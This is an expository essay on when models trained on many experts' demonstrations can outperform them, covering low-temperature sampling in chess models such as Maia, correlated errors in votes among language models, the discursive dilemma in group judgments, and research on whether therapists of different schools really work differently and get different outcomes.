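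Suppose three doctors see the same mix of patients. Each patient has one of three equally common illnesses, and only one of ten treatments works for each illness. Each doctor specialises in a different illness and always treats it correctly, but picks a treatment at random for the other two. Each doctor is therefore right in 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 40% of cases.

### Why the plain mixture can't win

A model trained with cross-entropy on equal shares of the doctors' decisions learns their mixture. Write fᵢ for expert i's policy, k for the number of experts and R for average reward. The mixture follows each expert in a share 1/k of its decisions, so:

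R(mixture) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

This is Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the mixture never beats the best expert. In the example, the mixture is right 40% of the time, the same as each doctor.

The proposition covers single decisions. Suppose a task needs two correct steps, and one expert always gets only the first right, and the other only the second. Both experts always fail, but a policy without memory that copies a random expert at each step succeeds a quarter of the time. If the policy takes its first step into account, it copies the same expert for both steps and always fails too.

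### What a low temperature changes

Language models usually apply a temperature τ by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. For any patient, the mixture gives the right treatment a probability of 40% and each of the nine wrong ones about 6.7%, so the model is right 40% of the time at τ = 1 and 80% of the time at τ = ½. As τ approaches zero, it almost always chooses correctly for all three illnesses, which none of the doctors can do.

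Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula for temperature, but it has the same limit. Their Proposition 2 concerns the policy that always takes the mixture's most probable action, f_max:

A pooled model that always picks its most probable output outperforms every expert if and only if there is some temperature τ between 0 and 1 such that sampling from the model at τ or any lower temperature also outperforms every expert.

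A low temperature therefore helps a model transcend only if the most common action is a better guide than the best expert.

Proposition 3 gives a case where this holds with just one expert. The expert acts optimally with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from |Y| actions:

f_ρ(y) = (1 − ρ) f\*(y) + ρ/|Y|

Here f\* is the optimal policy. Even if ρ is 0.9, the best action is still the most probable one, so a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the expert it copied.

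Proposition 4 covers experts like the doctors, each perfect in one field and random elsewhere. If there is one best action, the mixture gives it probability 1/k + (k − 1)/(k|Y|), and gives every other action only the second term. Low-temperature sampling then beats every expert, as long as the test cases come from at least two fields.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, but the best action needs only the largest share of the recorded decisions, which was 40% in the example. Propositions 3 and 4 also assume that mistakes are completely random, which is the most favourable case for voting.

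### Chess models that outplay their teachers

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each model learned only from players rated no higher than a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It saw the written list of moves but never the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

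At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about the 1500 level. The model capped at 1500 did not play above its cap.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder. If they blunder in different ways, each blunder has a low probability in the pooled data, and a low temperature nearly eliminates it.

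The researchers suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed to improve because its data were less diverse. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, they measured the entropy of players' choices, which is high when players spread their moves over many options. Entropy fell as the cap rose. On this account, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes.

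The entropy result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. It measures how much players differ, not whether their mistakes are independent, and it leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. Both successful models also reached only about 1500, so the limit could be what a small network can learn without access to the board.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. This doesn't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text. The researchers stress that removing errors is different from finding solutions that no human expert could devise.

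Chess also has an agreed measure of success. In the pool of ten therapists, the CBT question wins the vote because four of them practise CBT. If the other replies would have helped the patient just as much, voting removes variety without removing any mistakes.

### Maia and the committee of weak players

Maia, a different family of chess models, shows the same effect. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced these networks to predict human moves. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one of nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. Without searching ahead, Maia uses the position and the last few moves to pick the most probable human move, which is in effect the most popular choice among players of similar strength.

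In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each version of Maia plays above the level of its training data. They compare the weakest version to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes tend to average out. A Lichess page shows this version rated 1510 in a 15-minute game, about 400 points above the players it learned from. That is one rating in one format, but it matches the level of Zhang and colleagues' models, even though Maia, unlike them, can see the board.

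Many mistakes remain after the vote. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen undefended, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position that Anderson and colleagues describe, the Maias for players rated below about 1500 predict a tempting but wrong pawn move, so a committee of those players would choose it. The latest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves, according to *Chessformer* (2026).

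A model that copies weak players' mistakes may still have the information to avoid them. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which takes the player's rating as an input, in positions where it blundered at the lowest rating setting and found the best move at the highest. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy on average, and the accuracy barely changed with the rating setting. When the researchers retrained only the output layer, using the best moves as targets, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. This isn't transcendence, because Maia-2 had also learned from strong players.

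### Denoising, selection and generalisation

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) distinguishes three ways to outperform a pool of experts, including voting, and each has its own requirement for the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented facts, so the models could not have learned the answers elsewhere.

Skill denoising, or voting among experts, requires experts whose errors are uncorrelated. In a test with 100 simulated experts, each expert held the correct version of 20% of the facts and a randomly altered version of the rest. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 were split among many wrong answers. A model trained on all 100 answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but did about as well as a single expert at temperature 1.

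In skill selection, the model learns mainly from whoever knows the subject, which requires experts to contribute more in areas where they are better. Suppose each of the three doctors supplies 80% of the records for their own illness, and the other two supply 10% each. The plain mixture is then right in 80% + 20% × 1/10 = 82% of cases, twice as often as any doctor, without lowering the temperature. Proposition 1 no longer applies, because each doctor's share of the records depends on the illness.

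For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the plain mixture can transcend only if:

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r is an expert's average reward on question x, and g is that expert's share of the training data for the question. On average, the better expert on a question must also supply more of the answers to that question. This condition is not sufficient, because it also holds when expert a is better on every question and supplies most of the data, in which case the mixture does worse than a.

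In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and varied how closely experts kept to the clusters they knew. Models reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about the clusters they knew. The researchers generated each expert's errors at random, so they didn't test whether a model could reject a misconception that most experts share.

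In skill generalisation, the model combines knowledge from different experts. One expert might know who composed a song and another where that composer was born, so neither can say where the song's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. It then correctly answered 34% of two-step questions that required facts from different experts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. More varied wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. The models could recall nearly all the single facts, so their difficulty was in combining them. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, accuracy rose above 60%, because each step was then a question some expert could answer.

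### Two chess players, one game

Two experts who disagree can't form a majority, so any gain must come from choosing the right one at the right time. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired the strongest Maia with Leela, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The two played as a team against Stockfish, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed. The team's score is its average over 1,000 games, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½.

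| Who chooses when they disagree | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Maia always | 0.400 |
| Leela always | 0.352 |
| A strong chess program | 0.478 to 0.501 |
| A network trained on the team's results | 0.544 |
| A simulation of the rest of the game | 0.799 |

When a manager chose between the two players at random, the team scored above the weaker player and below the stronger one, although Shoresh and Loewenstein had considered that constant switching might prevent coherent plans. Switching may do less harm in chess than in most fields. *Chessformer* notes that a full description of the position, including whose turn it is and which special moves remain legal, contains everything relevant to what can happen next. A therapist who takes over a case halfway through has much less of the relevant information.

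The strongest chess program would have scored 0.942 playing alone, but it performed only moderately well as the manager. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela would play it. The trained network did better without seeing either recommendation, because it had learned which kinds of position suited which player. The simulation had access to the opponent's program, so it isn't a usable method, but it shows how much room there was for improvement.

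The advantage shrank when Leela was stronger than Maia. Both practical managers still improved on Leela alone when the difference in strength was modest, but neither did when it was larger. Even then, the simulation showed a few decisions where Maia's move was valuable.

### When experts share a mistake

In the three-doctor example, if the two doctors who don't specialise in an illness both choose the same wrong treatment for it, each doctor is right in a third of cases. A model trained equally on all three gives the wrong treatment two-thirds of the probability for every patient, so at low temperature it always chooses that treatment and is never right. If specialists instead supply 80% of the records for their own illness, a low-temperature model is always right. Who supplies the data therefore matters much more when experts share mistakes.

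Votes among language models show how common such mistakes can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether an answer was correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

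Adding voters can't remove an error that they share. *Odds Law* gives the exact limit. Let S stand for everything that the voters have in common on a question, such as their training, and let p(S) be the chance that each voter is right given S. As *Odds Law* (2026) proves, when the number of voters n grows:

P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < ½)

Suppose that on 90% of questions each voter has an 80% chance of being right, but that on the other 10% a common misconception lowers this to 30%. One voter is right 75% of the time. The majority vote of a very large group is right 90% of the time, because it gets nearly all of the first kind of question right and nearly all of the second kind wrong. The vote is therefore more accurate than a single voter overall, but less accurate on the questions where the misconception applies.

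The same paper calculates how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

If the correlation γ between votes is 0.2, 15 voters are worth about four independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise that number above five.

Developers can reduce the problem if they know where the errors overlap. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a system that learned to weight models favored those whose errors differed from the others', rather than simply the most accurate. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models to estimate how their errors overlapped, then used that estimate to choose how many votes a decision should need. That number depends on which mistake is worse, so a bare majority isn't always the best rule. Both methods need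 information about the models' past errors, which ordinary demonstrations don't provide.

### Three consistent clinicians, one inconsistent majority

Voting can also go wrong when the questions depend on one another. Suppose three clinicians agree to treat an anxious patient with exposure, in which she gradually faces what she fears, if and only if avoidance maintains her problem and she is ready for the treatment.

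| | Avoidance maintains the problem | The patient is ready | Use exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clinician B | Yes | No | No |
| Clinician C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each clinician is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the treatment that follows from them. Legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts, where most judges may find that the contract was valid and most may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, but only a minority finds the defendant liable.

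List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and prove that it affects far more than majority voting. Their proof covers every rule that accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives each person equal weight, and treats all propositions the same way, so that the group's answer on a proposition depends only on who accepts it. No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, are consistent, and include everything they imply.

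The clinicians' views illustrate the proof. Exactly two of them accept "avoidance maintains the problem", two accept "the patient is ready" and two accept "don't use exposure", so a rule that treats people and propositions equally must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. Rejecting them is also inconsistent, because rejecting "don't use exposure" means the group must use exposure, which implies the two conditions it has rejected.

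List and Pettit describe several ways to avoid the inconsistency, each giving up one of the requirements. The group can let one person decide. It can vote only on the two conditions and let those results settle the treatment, in which case this patient gets exposure, or vote only on the treatment, in which case she doesn't. It can also require a larger majority. With three propositions, requiring support from more than two-thirds of the group guarantees consistency, but here that means unanimity, so the clinicians would decide nothing.

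Some groups avoid the problem because their disagreements follow a pattern. List proves in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (2002) that majority judgments are consistent if an odd number of people can be ordered so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle. If Clinician C rejected both conditions, the order A, B, C would work and the group would adopt B's views. No order works for the views in the table.

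The result quickly drew replies. Chapman (2002), in *Rational Aggregation*, compared it with the older problem of combining people's preferences, which List and Pettit's work suggests may be a special case of the problem they studied. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, returned to the puzzle that their earlier work on courts had helped to identify. They begin with an individual, whose reasons for a decision should in principle make sense together, and then turn to integrity in group choice. List and Pettit concede that treating every proposition alike is a demanding requirement. Voting on the conditions first relaxes it, but people may disagree about which propositions come first. For example, a clinician who is sure that exposure is wrong for this patient might infer from this that the patient can't be ready.

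Numerical judgments have the same problem. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million workers and €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. The averages are inconsistent too, since the first two multiply to €3,090 billion and the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion. A model that learns the experts' average or median could therefore make inconsistent predictions if it estimates linked quantities separately.

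Dietrich and List also mention that adopting the complete set of judgments that the most people hold preserves the links. At least one person holds that set, so it is consistent. A language model that keeps its earlier answers in context does something similar one answer at a time, but its conclusion can depend on the order of the questions.

Suppose the pool contains five clinicians with A's views, four with B's and three with C's. Most of them believe that avoidance maintains the problem (9 to 3), that the patient is ready (8 to 4) and that exposure is wrong (7 to 5). If an ideal low-temperature model is first asked about avoidance, it answers "yes", and its later answers follow only A's and B's groups. Those clinicians believe by 5 to 4 that the patient is ready, so the model recommends exposure. If it is first asked whether to use exposure, it answers "no", and its later answers follow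 only B's and C's groups. Those clinicians believe by 4 to 3 that avoidance maintains the problem, so the model answers that it does and that the patient isn't ready. Both conversations are consistent and match the views of real clinicians, but the patient's treatment depends on which question came first.

List and Pettit point out that groups face the same difficulty over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere. Similarly, a therapy model that starts each session with no record of earlier ones could accept both conditions in March and reject exposure in April, even though no clinician in its pool holds that combination of views.

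## Do therapists of different schools really work differently?

In the imaginary pool of ten, every therapist gave their school's textbook answer to the remark about the sister. If real therapists do the same, a collection of transcripts has a separate mode for each school, and a learner can average the modes, mix them or switch between them. If therapists do much the same things whatever their school, the learner has less to mix up. Researchers have tested this by comparing recorded sessions with what leading members of each school consider ideal.

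### A hundred statements about one session

Comparing schools requires a way to describe any session without using one school's vocabulary. The psychologist Enrico Jones developed one in the 1980s, the Psychotherapy Process Q-set, which consists of 100 plainly worded statements. Of these, 41 describe the therapist, 40 describe the patient and 19 describe how the two interact (Ablon, Levy and Smith-Hansen, 2011, *The Contributions of the Psychotherapy Process Q-set to Psychotherapy Research*). One statement is that the therapist conveys a sense of nonjudgmental acceptance, and another is that the patient feels helped.

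A judge reads the transcript of a whole session and sorts the 100 statements into nine piles, from least to most characteristic of that session. The rules fix the size of each pile, with five statements at each extreme and 18 in the middle, so a judge who likes the therapist can't rate every good quality as highly characteristic. Each session becomes a list of 100 numbers from 1 to 9.

Ablon and Jones (1998), in *How Expert Clinician Prototypes of an Ideal Treatment Correlate With Outcome*, used the same statements to find out what each school aims for. They asked a panel of prominent psychodynamic therapists and one of prominent cognitive behavioural therapists to rate how well each statement described an ideal treatment. Members of each panel agreed closely with one another, but the two panels had clearly different ideals. Ablon and Jones combined each panel's ratings into a "prototype",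 a list of 100 scores. The correlation between a prototype and the scores for a real session measures how closely the session matches the ideal, including in what the therapist leaves out.

Researchers compared archived therapy sessions with the ideals described by panels of CBT and psychodynamic experts. The CBT therapists worked mostly as the CBT panel recommended. The psychodynamic therapists' sessions resembled both ideals.

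### Interpersonal therapy that looked like CBT

Ablon and Jones (2002), in *Validity of Controlled Clinical Trials of Psychotherapy*, repeated the exercise on a trial carefully designed to keep its treatments distinct. The US National Institute of Mental Health had randomly assigned 250 people with major depression to CBT, interpersonal therapy, an antidepressant or a placebo. The therapists averaged over 11 years of experience and followed detailed manuals, and reviewers checked tapes of their sessions. Ablon and Jones obtained transcripts for 29 CBT patients and 35 interpersonal therapy patients, usually one early and one late session for each. The judges did not know which therapy they were reading. A new panel of 11 experts provided the ideal for interpersonal therapy.

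| Sessions from | Match with the CBT ideal | Match with the interpersonal ideal |
|---|---|---|
| CBT | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Interpersonal therapy | 0.57 | 0.39 |

These figures are averages of transformed correlations, and 0.64 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.56. The interpersonal sessions matched the CBT ideal better than they matched the interpersonal ideal, and about as well as the CBT sessions did.

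The label was still somewhat informative, since interpersonal sessions matched the interpersonal ideal about twice as well as CBT sessions did. Other researchers had also rated sessions from this trial on how much therapists used the techniques in each manual. *Using Psychodynamic, Cognitive Behavioral, and Control Mastery Prototypes to Predict Change* (Pole, Ablon and O'Connor, 2008) cites that work as evidence that adherence ratings can distinguish therapies.

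Both results can be right, because the Q-set describes how therapist and patient interact rather than what they discuss. Ablon and Jones give the example of two therapists who both coach their patients, but on different topics. The cognitive therapist teaches a patient not to "catastrophize," and the interpersonal therapist teaches a patient to get on better with co-workers.

Topic matters when training a language model, because the model has to predict the words. "What is the evidence that people get tired of you?" and "What would you like your sister to know?" lead to different conversations, even if a judge would sort the Q-set cards similarly for both. The Q-set may also overstate how alike the therapists are, because 40 of its statements describe the patient. In an earlier comparison of psychodynamic therapy and CBT, 38 statements did not distinguish the two treatments, and Ablon and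 colleagues report that 26 of those described the patient's attitudes and emotions. The therapists' techniques differed much as their theories would predict. Psychodynamic therapists drew out troubling feelings and worked with the patient's relationship to the therapist, while CBT therapists encouraged and reassured patients and used reasoning to control distress.

It is also possible that almost any active, friendly session looks like CBT on this measure. The experts considered a supportive stance more characteristic of ideal CBT than of ideal interpersonal therapy, although therapists of most schools are supportive. A later study is consistent with this. Seven psychodynamic clinicians treated 17 patients with panic disorder in their usual way, without a manual, and their sessions also matched the CBT ideal better than the psychodynamic or interpersonal one.

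But therapists can match their own school's ideal. Pole and colleagues studied 208 sessions of control mastery therapy with one depressed woman. This therapy combines psychodynamic and cognitive ideas. In its view, patients suffer from irrational, often unconscious beliefs that pursuing normal goals is dangerous, and they test these beliefs on the therapist. Nine experts largely agreed on what an ideal session looks like, and the therapist's behaviour was closer to their ideal than to the psychodynamic or CBT ideal. A therapy can therefore draw on two schools and still be a recognisable, distinct method.

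### Which ideal went with recovery?

Ablon and Jones found in 1998 that patients in both psychodynamic therapy and CBT did better when their sessions were closer to the psychodynamic ideal, even though the CBT sessions contained very little of what the psychodynamic panel recommended. Closeness to the CBT ideal had no consistent link with improvement in either therapy.

In the depression trial, by contrast, Ablon and Jones found that closeness to the CBT ideal correlated with better results on all six outcome measures for CBT patients and on five of the six for interpersonal therapy patients. Closeness to the interpersonal ideal correlated with better results on two measures for CBT patients and three for interpersonal therapy patients.

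The studies disagree about the CBT ideal, but the first compared it with a psychodynamic ideal and the second with an interpersonal one. They also involved different patients, with only about 30 in each therapy. Recovery may also make sessions look closer to the ideal, because a patient who is getting better may talk more freely and think more highly of the therapist. In the depression trial, most of the individual statements that predicted improvement described the patient rather than the therapist.

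Another analysis of the same trial makes it doubtful that CBT helped through its teaching. According to Ablon and colleagues, patients in both therapies did better when they and their therapists explored emotions together. A more directive style, with teaching and set tasks, was not linked to better outcomes.

If the small psychodynamic element found in the CBT sessions in the 1998 study did help patients, a model trained on those sessions could easily lose it when run at low temperature, because low temperature, like a majority vote, favors the most common responses.

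### What master therapists do without a manual

Therapists in a trial know that someone will check their tapes. In *The Therapeutic Focus in Significant Sessions of Master Therapists*, Goldfried, Raue and Castonguay (1998) studied therapists who were free to work as they liked. The researchers asked about 30 experts from each of two schools which therapists they would send a close friend or relative to. They invited those with at least two nominations, and 22 cognitive behavioural and 14 psychodynamic-interpersonal therapists took part. The cognitive behavioural group included Arnold Lazarus, a well-known advocate of borrowing techniques from any school.

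Each therapist taped sessions with a patient who had anxiety, depression or both, until one session seemed to make a difference. That session had to deal with a central problem in the patient's relationships, visibly affect the patient and lead to some change within two weeks. The therapist then marked the part of the transcript that mattered most. Trained coders went through everything the therapist said, turn by turn, and noted, for example, whether the therapist spoke about thoughts or emotions, the past or the future, and the patient or someone else.

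The schools differed on only six of the 40 features, and about two of those could be due to chance. Cognitive behavioural therapists talked more about the future and about acquaintances and strangers. They also more often encouraged patients to try things between sessions and compared them with other people. Psychodynamic-interpersonal therapists referred to themselves more and more often pointed out themes that ran through the patient's life. They also paid more attention to emotion in the parts of sessions they considered most important.

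Goldfried, Castonguay and other colleagues had previously applied the same coding system to a trial in Sheffield, where therapists followed manuals. In that trial, 59% of the comparisons between schools showed a difference, compared with 15% among the master therapists.

The master therapists' important passages differed from the rest of their sessions on 63% of the features. In these passages, therapists from both schools said more about how patients saw and judged themselves, what they expected, and what they felt. They made more connections between people and periods in the patient's life. They were also more likely to give information and to contrast a realistic view of events with an unrealistic one. Goldfried and colleagues describe these passages as a blend of both schools.

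The study's design probably made the schools look more alike than they are. With 36 sessions, the researchers could reliably detect only large differences. They asked for sessions about relationships, the usual focus of psychodynamic-interpersonal therapy, and excluded patients with problems such as simple phobias, for which CBT has its own procedures.

Therapists may also talk about the same things for different reasons. In an earlier study of master therapists from the two schools, patients showed similar levels of emotion overall. But when identifying the most important part of a session, the psychodynamic-interpersonal therapists chose one where emotion was high, and the cognitive behavioural therapists chose one where it subsided. Both might ask the woman how she felt on Sunday, one to deepen the feeling and the other to calm it. If a model learned the question from both, its next reply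 would still have to serve one aim or the other.

### How far apart are the ideals?

The schools' ideals could be far apart even if therapists stray from them. In *Expert clinicians' prototypes of an adolescent treatment*, Goodman, Calderón and Midgley (2021) asked 39 experts to rate how well 100 statements from a version of the Q-set for teenagers described a typical session of their own type of therapy. The experts came from psychodynamic therapy, CBT, interpersonal therapy and mentalization-based treatment, which helps patients understand their own and other people's behaviour in terms of thoughts and feelings.

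All four ideals were positively correlated. The correlation was 0.82 between CBT and interpersonal therapy, 0.54 between CBT and psychodynamic therapy, and 0.53 between interpersonal and psychodynamic therapy. The mentalization ideal correlated at 0.75 or more with each of the others, and every statement its experts rated most characteristic also appeared near the top of another school's list. When the researchers controlled for this ideal, the correlation between CBT and psychodynamic therapy disappeared, while CBT and interpersonal therapy still correlated at 0.52. Goodman and colleagues suggest that all four schools promote mentalizing and that CBT and interpersonal therapy also share a supportive style.

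Part of the overlap comes from statements any competent therapist would agree on. All four panels wanted the therapist to be accepting and to help the young person make sense of experience, and none expected the young person to have trouble understanding the therapist. The panels disagreed about choices that therapists face constantly. The CBT panel gave high ratings to explaining the reasons for a technique and setting tasks to do between sessions. The psychodynamic panel rated structuring the session, giving direct reassurance and offering explicit advice among the least characteristic things a therapist could do.

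The psychodynamic experts also disagreed among themselves. A statistical analysis grouped the 39 experts by how similar their ratings were. Nine of the ten CBT experts fell into one group, but the ten psychodynamic experts were split across three, with five in one, three in another, and two in a group with most of the mentalization experts. The psychodynamic prototype is the average of all ten, so it may describe a session that none of them would consider typical. A developer who uses it as a standard for psychodynamic therapy could get the same kind of average that pooling produces.

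### How many therapists belong to one school?

Survey results vary widely depending on how the question is asked. The latest survey is the *Annual Member Survey 2026* from NCPS, a British professional body for counsellors and psychotherapists. Members could choose every approach that described their practice, and 65.6% chose integrative therapy, 57.0% person-centred therapy, 22.7% CBT and 22.0% psychodynamic therapy. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so many members who chose integrative therapy also chose a particular school.

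The integrative share is much lower when therapists report a main orientation. In *Psychologists conducting psychotherapy in 2022* (2023), 29% of 475 members of an American psychotherapy society were psychodynamic or relational, 27% were integrative and 19% were cognitive. In *Advantages and disadvantages of online psychotherapy and decisions to use it*, 20.1% of 283 therapists in Poland, Portugal, Germany and Sweden were integrative.

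In a Chinese survey, the share of therapists who appeared to blend orientations depended on the question. *National survey of therapeutic orientation and associated factors of counselors and psychotherapists* reports that 70.1% of respondents commonly used two or more orientations, but only 5.7% named integrative therapy as the one they used most. Someone who mainly practises CBT and regularly borrows from other orientations counts as blending under the first question and as a CBT therapist under the second. At the far end of the range of estimates, Babl, grosse Holtforth and colleagues (2016), in *Psychotherapy integration under scrutiny*, cite a finding that only 2% of therapists in private practice identify completely with a single orientation.

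### How therapists drift

Few therapists set out to combine schools. Behan (2022), in *Do clients train therapists to become eclectic and use the common factors?*, describes a study by Rihacek and Danelova of 22 integrative therapists whose careers had gone through three stages. They began by following one school. Then they met patients whom its methods didn't help, or whose problems its theory didn't explain. Finally, they put together a personal approach from several sources, often haphazardly. All 22 were already integrative when the researchers interviewed them, so the study doesn't show how many therapists stay with one school.

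Behan interviewed six clinical social workers in private practice, licensed for an average of 28 years. Two called themselves psychodynamic, two cognitive behavioural, one gestalt and one systemic. None claimed to be integrative or eclectic, yet all six had added ideas and techniques from other schools. They had learned mainly from their patients, and when Behan asked what makes therapy work, they talked about the relationship and being genuine rather than the principles of their school. One remembered asking a senior trainer how he had changed over his career, and he told her he was much more himself.

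Six volunteers are too few to represent a profession, but a survey that Behan cites found something similar. Therapists who considered themselves purely cognitive behavioural, psychodynamic or humanistic reported using more techniques from outside their school than from within it. This is not very striking, since each school has only a small share of the available techniques.

### What a label tells a developer

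If a developer sorts a large collection of transcripts by the therapist's stated school and trains a separate model on each group, the psychodynamic group will probably include hours of advice and encouragement, and some of the CBT group will come from therapists who have borrowed from other schools for 20 years. Transcripts from trials that used treatment manuals are likely to be more distinct, but even in those trials the interpersonal sessions looked much like CBT in style. About two-thirds of the NCPS members would not fit neatly into any one group.

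A model trained on only one therapist may still mix schools. If that therapist reflects feelings for half an hour and then brings out a thought record, the model will do the same. A session that mixes schools therefore doesn't prove that pooling has blended the experts' methods.

The overlap between schools also makes pooling less risky than the textbook replies suggest. Where therapists of every school would respond with the same acceptance and curiosity, a learner can switch between schools without making a mistake. But the studies describe whole sessions or long passages, and none compared how therapists answer the same remark at the same moment. Therapists from two schools could work similarly over an hour and still disagree about what to do when a patient starts to cry.

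Experienced therapists may have good reasons for combining methods, even if they never planned to. One of Behan's interviewees said she becomes more active when her "felt sense" prompts her to. A transcript used to train a model would include what she did next but not what she had sensed.

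## Does keeping to one school improve outcomes?

Even if patients do equally well with any school of therapy, they might do badly with a therapist who keeps switching between schools. Researchers have compared schools by randomly assigning patients to different therapies. They have also tested whether sticking closely to the chosen method helps, by rating recorded sessions and comparing the ratings with patients' progress. Most of these studies involve trained therapists delivering recognised treatments, so the results apply only indirectly to a model that switches between methods at random.

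### The case for common factors

In 1936, the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig noticed that patients had recovered under psychoanalysis, Christian Science and an early relative of cognitive therapy. The theories behind these treatments contradicted one another, so he argued that something they shared must explain the recoveries. *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* (Sanders, 2026) recounts that Rosenzweig's original list of possible common factors included the therapist's personality, the release of emotion and new learning. It also included a coherent theory, which could help patients organise their view of themselves.

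Rosenzweig opened his paper with the Dodo's ruling on a race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*: "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes." He assumed for the sake of argument, without data, that the treatments worked equally well. In 1975, Lester Luborsky and colleagues counted the trials that had found a significant difference between therapies and those that had not. They concluded that there was little evidence that any therapy was better than the others, and called this the Dodo bird verdict. Sanders objects that a lack of significant results can't show that therapies work equally well, because trials in clinical psychology are often so small that they miss a real but small difference about four times in five.

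The psychiatrist Jerome Frank developed Rosenzweig's idea. According to *Psychotherapy*, a paper on the role of meaning in treatment, Frank argued that all therapies help patients find a new meaning in their experiences and symptoms. Wampold's contextual model belongs to the same tradition. According to *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions*, Wampold contrasts it with a "medical model", in which particular techniques produce the benefit. If the medical model is right, some schools should get better results than others, and therapists who deliver the right techniques should do better than those who don't. The contextual model predicts small differences between schools and a larger role for the relationship between therapist and patient.

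Equal results would not settle the matter, however, because two schools could use different active ingredients that are about equally strong, or each could suit different patients, so that the differences cancel out on average. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* discusses why CBT and behavioural activation, a simpler treatment that concentrates on what patients do, get comparable results. Both may work by changing negative thinking, or CBT may have further ingredients that the trials didn't measure.

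### Do the schools get different results?

Researchers usually express the difference between two treatments as an effect size (*g* or *d*), which is the gap between the groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. An effect size of 0.20 means a random patient from the better treatment has a 56% chance of doing better than a random patient from the other.

In 1997, Wampold and colleagues pooled trials that directly compared "bona fide" therapies, treatments that trained therapists deliver with a serious intention to help. The restriction matters because some trials compare a favoured treatment with one that has little chance of working. *Psychotherapy Works* (Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "nondirective therapy" whose therapists were not allowed to offer advice or coping methods. Wampold and colleagues gave each difference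 between treatments a plus or minus sign at random, then checked whether the results were spread more widely around zero than chance would explain. They were not, which seemed to confirm the Dodo's verdict. Critics replied that most of the comparisons were between two forms of CBT, so they revealed little about differences between schools.

Sanders repeated the test with 165 randomised trials published from 1980 to 2021, covering 13,370 patients. This time the spread was much wider than chance would explain, so some treatments appear to work better than others. Sanders then asked whether the school of therapy explained the differences.

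| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Two treatments from the same school, ignoring which did better | 0.24 |
| Two treatments from different schools, ignoring which did better | 0.28 |
| CBT against all other schools | 0.15 in favour of CBT |

The first two figures are not significantly different, so two treatments from different schools differed little more than two from the same school. Both figures overstate the real differences, because even identical treatments produce slightly different results by chance. In a trial of 65 patients, the median size here, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.20. The last figure doesn't have this problem, because wins and losses can cancel out. Sanders sometimes compares the gap between two forms of CBT with CBT's lead over other schools, which makes the choice of school look less important than it may be.

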